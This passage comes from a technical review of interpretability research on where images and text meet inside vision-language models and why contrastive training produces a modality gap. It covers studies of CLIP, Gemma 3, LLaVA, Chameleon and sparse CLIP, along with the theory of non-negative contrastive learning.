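$$f_c=\frac{\sum_{j\in c} w_j}{\sum_{l} w_l}$$

where $w_j$ is the neuron's activation on picture $j$. They computed this share separately for words, letters and backgrounds. A neuron is colour-multimodal if it has a high share for the same colour in all three. Since no picture contains red in more than one of the three ways, the shares for red cannot add up to more than 1. An ideal "red" neuron would have about one third for each, compared with about 9 percent by chance. Arias and colleagues do not state how high a share must be to count.

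The lower layers contain many neurons for visible colour, and neurons for a particular written colour word become more common with depth. Arias and colleagues report a smaller number of colour-multimodal neurons, which respond to both a colour and its written name, in the shallower layers. They attribute this to colour being a low-level property that a network can represent early. This is plausible for visible colour but less so for the word, because a neuron early in a ResNet receives input from only a small part of the picture, and that part may not contain a whole word. The paper's examples show that colour-multimodal neurons exist, but not how early a neuron can respond to "red" as a word.

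*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that depth depends on the concept in Gemma 3, Google's open decoder-based model. The study adds a concept's vector to the activations at different layers and records where this affects the output most. The effect is strongest in the middle layers for emotions and near the end of the network for abstract concepts. For visual styles it is spread over all layers, and for concrete things it peaks at two depths. Each vector spans many neurons, so the results apply to a layer's representation as a whole, not to individual neurons.

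### Images and words in Gemma 3

Two studies of the same model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, appear to disagree about where its images and words meet. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked backward from words to pictures. They gave the model a word such as "Jupiter", recorded the activation vector at a chosen layer, and subtracted the average for 100 other words to isolate what was distinctive about it. They then started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels step by step to find

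$$I^*=\arg\max_I\ \cos\big(\mathrm{rep}_\ell(I),\,\mathrm{rep}_\ell(w)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{rep}_\ell(w)$ is the word's vector at layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{rep}_\ell(I)$ is a weighted average over the image's patches. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which had no part in the optimization, what the picture showed. A recognizable Jupiter in the picture would mean the model represents the word and the planet similarly at that layer.

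One study tested more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. At layer 1, when the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, about 70 percent of the seasons, half of the activities and 30 percent of the celebrities. Guessing among the four seasons would give 25 percent. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals. The method failed for famous people and nationalities at every layer. Many pictures contained the written word instead of the thing, so for some concepts the method found that the model reads text in images.

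Recognition dropped to almost nothing for nearly every category in layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly in layers 25 and 30. Wybitul and colleagues got the same result with a simpler test, in which they compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In the early and late layers, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit, but around layers 15 to 22 both words were closer to white noise than to any photograph. InternVL 3 did not show this drop, so it may be peculiar to Gemma 3. A failed search may also mean only that the optimization did not find the right picture, so Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on alignment.

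In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced each of Gemma's MLPs with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a few active features from a large dictionary. They traced how features influence one another on individual prompts, and human experts labelled the features from the images and texts that activated them. Features that encode both a visual and a verbal concept appeared only from about layer 20. Earlier layers were largely specific to one modality, and the two streams merged fully in the last layers.

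They also place the integration of visual information in the middle layers, around layer 15, because a transcoder trained on images and text left less variance unexplained than one trained on text alone, and the difference was largest there. This is weak evidence for integration because each transcoder's reconstruction error was measured on the kind of data it was trained on. The difference may only mean that mixed data are easier to reconstruct than plain text at those layers.

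The layer-20 result also depends on the dictionary. A much larger share of features never became active in early layers, so the transcoders may have missed shared features there. A dictionary can also split a shared concept into an image version and a text version, as Dhimoïla and colleagues showed for CLIP. Yang and colleagues do not count the joint features per layer, and they say that relying on human labelling hinders quantitative evaluation. They do show that the features affect the model's answers, since suppressing the features for Mars and activating those for Earth changed its answer about a picture of Mars to "Earth".

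### The last tenth of CLIP's image encoder

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) studied only image encoders, so their "text" is pictures of words, as it was for Goh and colleagues. They compared three Vision Transformers of about a billion parameters each: a CLIP model; a model from the DINO family, which learns from images without captions; and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

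At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to recognize 143 kinds of object from photographs and tested it on pictures of the objects' names. They also trained on the names and tested on the photographs. Success means the layer represents a horse and the written word "horse" similarly enough for a classifier trained on one to recognize the other. As a baseline, they trained and tested on the same modality.

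In CLIP, recognition of photographs rose steeply from 40 percent of the network's depth, and recognition of written words from 60 percent. Transfer between the two began to rise noticeably only after 90 percent, which would be the last two or three layers of a 24-layer encoder. In DINO and MAE, which are trained without captions, recognition within each modality was good by 60 to 70 percent of the depth, but transfer stayed near chance throughout. The only caption-free model with clear transfer was a DINO with 7 billion parameters, which was also trained on more images.

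In CLIP's deepest layers, the alignment between images and written words reflects meaning as well as spelling. Karki and colleagues tested this with 90 pairs of similarly spelled words, such as "horse" and "house". In the early and middle layers, a photograph was about equally similar to both written words, but in the deepest layers it became closer to the correct one. This is good evidence about whole layers, but not about how many neurons carry the shared meaning.

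### Models trained on both modalities from the start

LLaVA and Gemma 3 are language models that were adapted to images, which could explain the depth at which images and text meet in them. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compared adapted models (LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U) with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch to read and generate both images and text.

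One study measured the cosine similarity between image and text tokens at each layer for 10,000 captioned photographs. In LLaVA-OneVision, the similarity rose from about 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last. In Emu3, it started at a similar level but fell to zero, and in Chameleon it never exceeded 0.10. The study also clustered the token vectors and scored how completely the clusters separated the two modalities, with 1 meaning complete separation. The score was 1 at every layer of Chameleon and Emu3, but fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the late layers of LLaVA-OneVision. The other adapted models behaved like LLaVA-OneVision.

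The separated models still answer questions about images, so the information has to cross somewhere. Serra and colleagues blocked the text tokens' attention to particular image positions to find out where. The table gives scores for answering questions about images and for captioning:

| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
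| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, much of the image information that the text depends on passes through a single marker token after the image. LLaVA-OneVision relies entirely on the image tokens instead. Serra and colleagues write that in both natively multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3, blocking the marker token hurts performance more than blocking all the image tokens. On questions, however, Emu3's performance drops more when the image tokens are blocked.

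They propose that three conditions together produce the separation: generating images as well as text, training from scratch, and using an image tokenizer that captures local detail instead of meaning. Their comparison shows that generating images is not enough, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images but mix the modalities in the late layers. It cannot distinguish the effects of the other two conditions, because Chameleon and Emu3 meet both and all the adapted models start from a pretrained language model.

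The late peak of multimodal neurons in LLaVA 1.5 may therefore be typical only of adapted language models. Chameleon could still have multimodal neurons despite its separate clusters, because two vectors can share an active neuron and point in different directions. But the counting rule of Xu and colleagues would probably miss many of these neurons, because it requires more than four active image tokens and Chameleon gathers much of an image's meaning in one. When Serra and colleagues hid this end-of-image token from the text during further training, the model learned to pass the information through other tokens.

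### Do the depth results conflict?

The studies differ in what they measured as much as in what they found:

| Study | Model | What it examined | Where images and text meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5, InternVL 2.5 | Single neurons | Mostly in the high layers |
| Arias and colleagues | CLIP image encoder (ResNet) | Single neurons, colours only | Shallower layers |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Learned features | From about layer 20 of 34 |
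| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Whole representations | From layer 1, almost absent at layers 15 and 20 |
| Karki and colleagues | CLIP image encoder (Vision Transformer) | Whole representations | Last tenth of the encoder |
| Serra and colleagues | Six vision-language models | Whole representations | Late layers if adapted, little or no mixing if trained from scratch |

The contrast between "only in the deepest layers" and "from layer 1" mostly disappears when layers are counted through the whole system. Before an image reaches the first layer of Gemma's language model, it has passed through every layer of a SigLIP encoder, which was trained to match images with text. If SigLIP resembles CLIP in this respect, its last layers already bring pictures and their meanings together, and layer 1 of the language model comes right after them. The connection between the encoder and the language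 model still has to translate the encoder's output into something close to Gemma's own word vectors, and the layer-1 result suggests that it does this for at least some concepts. Schwettmann and colleagues had found no sign of such a translation before GPT-J's first layer, but their test was narrower.

Whole image and text representations can also align without any multimodal neuron. If neuron A fires only on apples in pictures, neuron B fires only on the word "apple", and both add the same vector to their token, the two tokens become more alike even though each neuron responds to only one modality. Conversely, a layer can contain a perfect multimodal neuron while its image and text tokens remain dissimilar. Suppose neuron C fires on both the picture and the word and adds a vector of length 1, while each token also carries a vector of length 5 that is specific to its modality and orthogonal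 to the other vectors. The cosine similarity between the tokens is then 1/26, or about 0.04.

This removes the contradiction between early alignment in Gemma 3 and the one-modality features that Yang and colleagues found in its early layers, since those features could act like A and B. It may also explain why joint features appear in the middle layers, at about the depth where Wybitul and colleagues could no longer match words with pictures. The joint features would then act like C, and large modality-specific components would hide them from a cosine measure. The white-noise result fits this, but InternVL 3 has no such collapse, so the reason may lie in Gemma's training.

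The two CLIP results are also compatible. Karki and colleagues tested whether a classifier for 143 kinds of object transfers between photographs and words, and a few early neurons for "red" would hardly affect that transfer. The encoders differed too. Karki and colleagues used a Vision Transformer, in which attention gives even the first layer access to the whole picture, while Arias and colleagues studied a ResNet. A direct test would apply the colour criterion to the neurons in each layer of a Vision Transformer.

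## What theory says contrastive training should do to single neurons

The studies discussed so far examined trained networks. Theorists ask what neurons the contrastive loss should produce. At the output of a dense dual encoder, where nearly every coordinate is nonzero on every input, the loss does not determine what the individual neurons will be.

### Rotating the output

Rotating the image and caption embeddings together changes no similarity, because a rotation matrix $R$ multiplied by its transpose gives the identity matrix:

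$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x^\top R^\top R\,y=x\cdot y$$

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states as a theorem that rotating the embeddings does not change any objective that depends only on pairwise similarities, as the contrastive loss does. CLIP can realize every rotation exactly because each encoder ends in a linear map. Multiplying both maps by the same rotation matrix $R$ gives another CLIP model with the same architecture and the same loss.

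Two coordinates are enough to see what this does to a count:

| | Image | Caption | Similarity | Image share, coordinate 1 | Image share, coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.28 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After rotation by 45 degrees | (0.14, 0.99) | (0.99, 0.14) | 0.28 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The first model has two balanced coordinates. The second has one text-dominant and one image-dominant coordinate, and it matches images with captions equally well.

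Stuart and Wolf treat CLIP as an estimate of how much more often an image and a caption occur together than they would by chance. They prove that two separate encoders can approximate any such relationship arbitrarily closely. But better training would not determine what single neurons represent, because the target is one number per image-caption pair, and rotating both encoders' outputs together leaves those numbers unchanged.

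Training can still favor particular axes for reasons outside the loss. The final linear maps usually start from random values with the same distribution in every direction. Plain gradient descent would preserve this symmetry, because rotating the starting maps would rotate the whole training run. But Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes.

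How much the optimizer matters is unclear, but CLIP's axes do not look arbitrary. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compared each output coordinate's average on images with its average on captions, in CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP. The two averages were nearly equal for most coordinates but differed by several tenths for a few, and two coordinates were enough to separate images from captions perfectly. In a randomly rotated model, a gap of 0.82, the size Liang and colleagues measured, would typically leave a difference of about 0.036 in each of 512 coordinates. Something in training must therefore have aligned the gap with a few axes. The loss might explain why the gap occupies few directions, but not why those directions coincide with coordinates.

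### Requiring non-negative outputs

Wang and colleagues remove most of this freedom by applying ReLU to the encoder's output, which makes every output zero or positive. The dot product then has no negative terms to cancel positive ones. A matched pair can therefore score high only through coordinates that are active in both the image and the caption, and an unrelated pair can score near zero only if its image and caption activate different coordinates.

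Suppose a horse photograph and its caption both have the embedding (1, 0), and a car photograph and its caption both have (0, 1). Rotating these vectors by even one degree makes an entry negative, so if entries must stay non-negative, the only possible change is to swap the two coordinates. This works because each embedding has only one non-zero entry. If the embeddings were (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), a rotation of up to about 37 degrees in either direction would keep every entry non-negative, and the coordinates would again be undetermined.

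The theory behind this is an equivalence with non-negative matrix factorization, an older technique that approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Here the table $\bar A$ has a row for every possible image and a column for every possible caption. Each entry is the probability that the two occur as a pair, divided by the square root of the product of their separate probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that, up to a constant,

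$$\lVert \bar A-F_VF_L^\top\rVert^2 = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[f_V\cdot f_L\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated}}\big[(f_V\cdot f_L)^2\big]$$

where $f_V$ and $f_L$ are the non-negative embeddings of an image and a caption. The rows of $F_V$ and $F_L$ are these embeddings, each multiplied by the square root of its input's probability. The proof consists of multiplying out the square on the left. The right-hand side is a contrastive loss, since it rewards similarity in matched pairs and penalizes it in unrelated ones.

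The equivalence holds for this "spectral" loss, which differs from CLIP's. Further results need assumptions about the data. Wang and colleagues suppose that every pair belongs to a hidden class, and that the image and the caption have nothing in common beyond this class. If the output has as many coordinates as there are classes, one optimal solution gives class $c$ its own coordinate, with the value

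$$\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

for an image or a caption $x$. The horse coordinate is then active on an input to the extent that the input is probably about horses, so it is multimodal in the strict sense. It is also balanced, because its average over all images and its average over all captions both equal $\sqrt{P(c)}$.

The theory gives less reason to expect a neuron to respond equally to images and captions than to expect it to represent a single concept. If a coordinate represents horses and is equally active on images and captions, multiplying it by four on every image and dividing it by four on every caption keeps all values non-negative and leaves every dot product unchanged. The coordinate still represents horses, but images now supply 94 percent of its activation. Wang and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for images paired with images, under the further assumption that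 every class has at least one input belonging to it alone. In that setting both sides share one encoder, so this rescaling is impossible.

Rescaling embeddings to length one, as CLIP does, restricts this freedom but still allows single-modality coordinates. Suppose every image has a value of 0.6 in a coordinate that captions never use, and every caption has 0.6 in one that images never use. The rest of each vector then has length 0.8, so a perfect match scores 0.64 instead of 1. If unrelated pairs score zero and the logit scale is 100, the loss is practically zero whether matches score 0.64 or 1. A low temperature therefore allows such coordinates with almost no increase in loss.

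Wang and colleagues ran their experiments only on images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and when they trained on pairs of photographs from the same class, activity concentrated in about ten coordinates, as the theory predicts. When they trained without labels, about 90 percent of the outputs were zero for each image. The uniqueness assumption held only roughly, because even the most sparsely represented CIFAR-10 images activated two coordinates instead of one. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues later cited the equivalence in *Sparse CLIP* (2026) to justify a ReLU at CLIP's output, but they also had to make the output much wider.

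### Initialization and low temperature

In a dense model, rotation can move the modality gap from one coordinate to another but cannot remove it, because rotation preserves distances. The gap can appear as one coordinate with opposite signs for images and text, a few coordinates that favor one modality, or a slight bias toward one modality in every coordinate. The causes of the gap may therefore help explain why single-modality neurons exist.

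Liang and colleagues first trace the gap between image and caption embeddings to random initialization. An untrained network maps its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialized ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings is 0.99, even if the inputs are pure noise. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, so image and caption embeddings are separated before training starts.

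The second part of their account is that contrastive training at low temperature preserves the separation. They shifted CLIP's image and caption embeddings toward each other and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. In a simulation with six pairs on a sphere, the low-temperature rise in loss appeared only when two of the pairs were mismatched, meaning that each image was closer to the other pair's caption than to its own.

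Liang and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch at a temperature of 0.01. One started with a gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. For the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the gap to 0.04, but training widened it again to 0.75. Initialization therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can produce one even when there is almost none at the start.

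If initialization alone separated the modalities, the coordinates that separate them would carry no content. Their averages would differ only because of two random initializations, and a different random seed would change which coordinates differ.

### Mismatched pairs and a learned temperature

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, explain why mismatched pairs matter. In their model, one coordinate holds the whole gap, with the value $\gamma$ on every image and $-\gamma$ on every caption. The remaining coordinates hold the content, as unit vectors $h_x$ and $h_y$ scaled down to make room:

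$$x\cdot y=(1-\gamma^2)\,h_x\cdot h_y-\gamma^2$$

The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so the final $-\gamma^2$ cancels. What remains is the factor $1-\gamma^2$, which shrinks all differences, just as a higher temperature would. A larger gap thus makes every comparison less decisive. This raises the loss on correct matches and lowers it on wrong ones. The following table applies the two-candidate formula $\log(1+e^{-d/\tau})$ to a correct match with a margin of 0.10 and a wrong one with a margin of −0.05 (invented numbers), and adds a gap of $\gamma=0.6$:

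| Temperature | Comparison | Loss without gap | Loss with gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Correct | 0.00005 | 0.0017 | +0.0016 |
| 0.01 | Wrong | 5.007 | 3.240 | −1.767 |
| 0.1 | Correct | 0.313 | 0.424 | +0.110 |
| 0.1 | Wrong | 0.974 | 0.866 | −0.108 |

At a temperature of 0.01, one wrong match outweighs about a thousand correct ones, so a gap helps even if errors are rare. At 0.1, a single correct match cancels the gap's benefit.

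At the start of training, nearly all pairs are mismatched. Yaras and colleagues prove that the gap then grows, and it grew in all of 100 randomly initialized CLIP models, by about 0.15 on average in the first ten steps. Later, when most pairs match, the model can lower the loss by closing the gap or raising the logit scale. Both happen, but the logit scale rises faster. In their model, when $\gamma$ falls to a hundredth of a small starting value, the logit scale rises roughly tenfold. The loss then becomes so small that further training does little to close the gap. They prove that the gap cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is training time. Between times 1,000 and 1,000,000, that bound falls only by a factor of four.

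The proof assumes that all pairs stay matched by a fixed margin, which is unrealistic for web data. Its practical prediction held up in small models trained on COCO, where fixing the temperature at 0.1 reduced the gap from 0.294 to 0.019.

The gap coordinate in this model is constant within each modality, so it represents no concept, but it would count as balanced under the Modality Dominance Score, which ignores signs. In the rotation example, the second coordinate is the gap, with $\gamma=0.6$. Rotating by 45 degrees mixes the gap with the content and makes both coordinates unbalanced.

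### Unequal information in images and captions

Schrodi and colleagues argue that the main cause is in the data. A photograph shows far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder cannot predict which details the caption will include. This limits how closely a matched pair can align. Once pairs reach that limit, the model can reduce the loss further only by pushing unrelated images and captions apart. The loss never compares one image with another, so this pressure acts only between the modalities.

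They tested this with synthetic images of digits that varied in five attributes, such as colour and thickness, and with captions that named the digit and between one and five of the attributes. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. In CLIP models trained on 12 million web images, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length also widened the gap. This is the best evidence that the data matter, because only the captions changed. Filtering out poorly matched pairs also narrowed the gap, but much less in larger models. In the smallest models of one benchmark, the gap on COCO fell from 0.73 to between 0.35 and 0.52, while in the largest it fell only from 0.875 to about 0.85.

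Of these accounts, the non-negative theory is the most informative about neurons for particular concepts. Suppose captions of red cats mention the colour only half of the time. One optimal solution in this theory then has a "red" coordinate that is fully active on the caption "a red cat" and half active on every picture of a red cat. Its average activation over all inputs is the same for images and captions. But if we compute the image's share of the activation for each pair that activates the coordinate, the average share is two thirds, because the share is one third when the caption mentions the colour and one when it does not. This pairwise rule therefore makes the coordinate look biased toward images, although it represents the same concept in both modalities.

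### A gap between two encoders for the same kind of data

Mager and colleagues argue that the loss creates the gap. They gave two encoders the same architecture and starting weights, and trained them on pairs of differently distorted copies of handwritten digits, so neither different modalities nor different initializations could cause a gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings were still 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder an embedding came from. The distance fell to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09, and above that the classifier did little better than chance. A census of this model at low temperature could therefore classify some coordinates as "single-modality" even though both encoders process digits.

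Their explanation starts from the loss of one image at very low temperature, which is approximately

$$\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ to caption $j$. If the model can rank every pair correctly, this is zero. If some errors are unavoidable, the model can reduce their cost without correcting them by drawing all similarities toward their mean. Mager and colleagues infer that the captions then form a tight cluster far from the image. The last step does not follow from the formula alone, since placing all images and captions at a single point would also make the similarities equal. The argument explains why similarities become compressed better than why the two clusters separate.

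Their remedy, xNCE, replaces some of the unrelated captions in the loss with unrelated images, and some of the unrelated images with unrelated captions. If the modalities drift apart, an image becomes more similar to other images than to its own caption, and the loss rises. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with xNCE, most of the gap disappeared, as expected from their account.

Theory also predicts that better encoders, which make fewer errors, have smaller gaps. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks fairly steadily as either encoder grows, except for a small rise for the two largest image encoders when the text encoder is also very large.

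### Where the accounts conflict

The experiments rule out different starting weights as the main cause of the gap, since a gap appears without them and can close despite them. They also show that a gap can form without unequal information, because the two copies of a digit are equally informative on average. But random distortion removes different details from each copy, so neither encoder can predict exactly what the other receives. Random starting weights, bad captions, missing details and distortion all produce wrong matches, which favor a gap when the temperature is low.

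The level of the temperature matters more to the modality gap than whether the model learns it. Yaras and colleagues attribute the persistence of the gap to a learned temperature, whereas Schrodi and colleagues found that freezing the temperature made the gap larger. Schrodi and colleagues trained a model on complete captions and then on heavily shortened ones, which called for less confident predictions. With a frozen temperature, the model could become less confident only by changing its embeddings, and its gap grew more. Both results fit the model of Yaras and colleagues, which multiplies the logit scale by $1-\gamma^2$.

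*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* disagrees more fundamentally. It proves that with unlimited data and sufficiently powerful encoders, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero, at any temperature, even if each modality occupies only a cone. The proof allows every image embedding to coincide with its caption's, so it excludes the errors that the other accounts rely on. The paper attributes the gap to dimension collapse, in which images and captions each use only part of the available space. If they lie in two different hyperplanes, the gap can shrink only to the smallest angle between these planes. The paper shows that CLIP's embeddings do occupy partly different subspaces, but it does not explain why training produces this collapse.

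Under collapse, some directions should vary with the content of one modality and hardly at all with the other, whereas in the model of Yaras and colleagues the gap coordinate is constant for both. Schrodi and colleagues found that the coordinates separating images from captions vary widely in one modality and hardly at all in the other. This favours collapse as a description of CLIP's most lopsided coordinates, which may therefore carry content as well as an offset.

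## How contrastive recipes change the share and the balance

Theory largely does not determine the output neurons of an ordinary dual encoder, so only experiments can show how a training recipe affects them. An ideal experiment would train several models on the same data, change one ingredient at a time and count the multimodal neurons in each by the same rule. No existing comparison meets this standard. Some change several ingredients at once, and the best controlled one did not count neurons.

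### Supervision within each modality

CLIP's loss compares images only with captions. DeCLIP, a later variant, adds losses that compare images with images and texts with texts. Yan and colleagues expected these extra losses to produce more single-modality neurons, a reasonable guess because a loss that compares two views of the same photograph rewards the model for encoding details that no caption mentions.

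To test it, they applied the Modality Dominance Score, a neuron's average share of activation from the image side of matched pairs, to CLIP, to DeCLIP and to CLIP with either of two extra modules on its output. The modules are a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a small network trained by non-negative contrastive learning (NCL). Yan and colleagues report these classes:

| Model | Text-dominant | Cross-modal | Image-dominant |
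|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.5% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| DeCLIP | 17.3% | 64.5% | 18.3% |
| CLIP + NCL | 12.1% | 73.9% | 14.0% |
| CLIP + SAE | 19.7% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

DeCLIP has fewer cross-modal coordinates than CLIP (64.5 percent, down from 82) and more of both other kinds, as expected. But the cutoffs are one standard deviation from the mean, so a bell curve would put about 16 percent of scores in each outer class. DeCLIP's figures are close to that, while CLIP's are unusual. The drop may therefore mean only that DeCLIP lacks CLIP's few extreme coordinates. Yan and colleagues also describe DeCLIP's scores as less centred. A wider spread would be better evidence of specialization because it does not depend on the cutoffs, but they do not report the standard deviations.

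DeCLIP and CLIP also differ in their training data. Yan and colleagues describe all four models as sharing one structure and differing in their training objectives, but they took DeCLIP from a separate public release, and its developers had trained it on far fewer image-text pairs than OpenAI used for CLIP. Data can matter here, since Schrodi and colleagues widened the modality gap just by shortening captions. The comparison suggests that within-modality supervision produces more specialized coordinates, but it cannot rule out other causes.

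The captions that activate DeCLIP's coordinates do not support the idea of cleaner specialization either. In the coherence test of Yan and colleagues, the captions that most activated a CLIP coordinate were more alike than random ones in 59 percent of comparisons. In DeCLIP, which has almost four times CLIP's proportion of text-dominant coordinates, the figure was only 46 percent, which is worse than chance. (They also report a relative gain in similarity, but it divides by the similarity of random captions, which can be close to zero, so the percentages are safer.) The test of whether text-dominant coordinates pick out more coherent captions than image-dominant ones is also still negative, at −0.059 for DeCLIP and −0.069 for CLIP.

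### Modules added to a finished CLIP

The other two rows of the table describe modules that Yan and colleagues added to CLIP, leaving its encoders unchanged. They trained each module on about 2.9 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The autoencoder has 1,024 features, the same as the number of coordinates in CLIP's output, and keeps at most 32 active per input. The NCL module is a small network that maps CLIP's embeddings to new ones under a contrastive loss. Yan and colleagues describe its outputs as non-negative, but the code in their appendix ends in a linear layer with no ReLU. If they ran the code as printed, the outputs could be negative, and the theory of non-negative contrastive learning would not apply to them.

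Because the encoders are identical, this comparison isolates the effect of the autoencoder rather than the effect of the training recipe. The cross-modal class shrinks from 82 to 34 percent when an autoencoder re-expresses the same embeddings, so differences in what CLIP learned cannot explain the change. The drop from CLIP to DeCLIP is only about a third as large.

Even the figure of 34 percent depends heavily on the exact cutoff. Measure each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and let $h$ be the average for the image-dominant features, $-a$ for the text-dominant ones and $m$ for those in between. The mean and the variance then require

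$$0.459\,h-0.197\,a+0.344\,m=0,\qquad 0.459\,h^2+0.197\,a^2+0.344\,m^2\le 1$$

with $a$ at least 1. The largest $h$ that satisfies both conditions is about 1.08. The image-dominant features therefore sit, on average, barely above the cutoff of 1, and at least half of them must lie below 1.17. Raising the cutoff to 1.17 standard deviations would move those features into the cross-modal class, which would grow from 34 to at least 57 percent of the total.

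The autoencoder's features are spread more evenly over the three classes than CLIP's, and Yan and colleagues call its distribution the most balanced of the four. But its image-dominant class exceeds its text-dominant class by 26 percentage points, compared with 10 in CLIP and 1 in DeCLIP.

Sparse features also raise a difficulty that dense coordinates do not. With 32 of 1,024 features active, a typical feature is zero on both the image and the caption of most pairs, and the image's share of that pair is then zero divided by zero. Yan and colleagues remove features that never fire, but they do not state how they treat silent pairs. Take two invented features, each active on one pair in a hundred:

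| Treatment of silent pairs | Fires equally on image and caption | Fires on the image only |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Count their share as 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| Count their share as 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Only the first treatment clearly separates the two features. Under the last one, the score mostly measures how often a feature fires.

The modules do make the class names fit better. Image-dominant features now select more coherent images than text-dominant features do, and text-dominant features select more coherent captions, but the advantage is at most 3 percentage points in the proportion of comparisons won. These results also seem sensitive to how Yan and colleagues trained the modules. In their first preprint, captions selected by NCL features were much more coherent than those selected by autoencoder features, with relative gains of 0.59 and 0.24 respectively.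 In the published paper, the gains are 0.45 for NCL and 0.74 for the autoencoder, while the figures for CLIP and DeCLIP are practically unchanged.

Yan and colleagues conclude from the four models that making units represent a single concept more consistently also makes them more specific to one modality. Results from a model with sparsity built into its training give reason to doubt this.

### Sparsity during training

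Qin and colleagues added a ReLU after CLIP's final linear map, so that no output can be negative, and made the output much wider. They trained the whole model from the start with the usual contrastive loss, without reconstruction or a limit on the number of active features.

The two changes work only together, because non-negative outputs can keep unrelated inputs apart only if those inputs activate different features. If every input activated 260 features at random, two unrelated inputs would share about 132 active features on average in a 512-wide output, but about one in a 55,296-wide output.

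Qin and colleagues tested the design on small ViT-B/32 models, changing only the ReLU and the output width. They trained each model for 30 epochs on the same 15 million image-text pairs. Without the ReLU, a wider output did not improve accuracy, and every feature stayed active. With the ReLU at the normal width, accuracy fell below that of the dense model. With both changes, accuracy rose as the output grew, while the number of active features levelled off.

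Qin and colleagues also compared the ReLU with two standard ways of forcing sparsity, an L1 penalty on the size of the activations and a TopK rule that keeps the 512 largest. Both made the output very sparse from the start of training and gave much lower accuracy. With the ReLU, sparsity developed gradually. In other runs they varied the cap on the logit scale, the inverse of the temperature. A lower cap left fewer features active, but at a cap of 20 accuracy dropped substantially. They have no full explanation for the link between temperature and sparsity.

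These small ablations recorded only zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and the number of active features, not how many features were multimodal. They therefore show how to make CLIP sparse and accurate, but not which ingredient makes its features multimodal.

Qin and colleagues then trained two large models on 2.2 billion pairs for about six epochs. The image encoder was a ViT-L/14, and they widened its output 72 times, from 768 to 55,296 dimensions, the most that 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold. One model had a logit scale cap of 50 and the other a cap of 40. On average, 0.66 percent of the features were active in the former and 0.47 percent in the latter, or roughly 365 and 260 features per input. The table compares them with a dense ViT-L/14 baseline, in percent:

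| Test | Dense baseline | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of ImageNet and five related tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Naming the object inside a given box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

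Sparsity hurts classification only slightly and helps with single objects. But on retrieval, the task closest to the training objective, the sparser model scores up to 5.7 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspect that a sparse model mostly captures the main subject of a picture, whereas the captions in this test usually mention several. If so, its features may cover a scene less completely than the dense embedding does.

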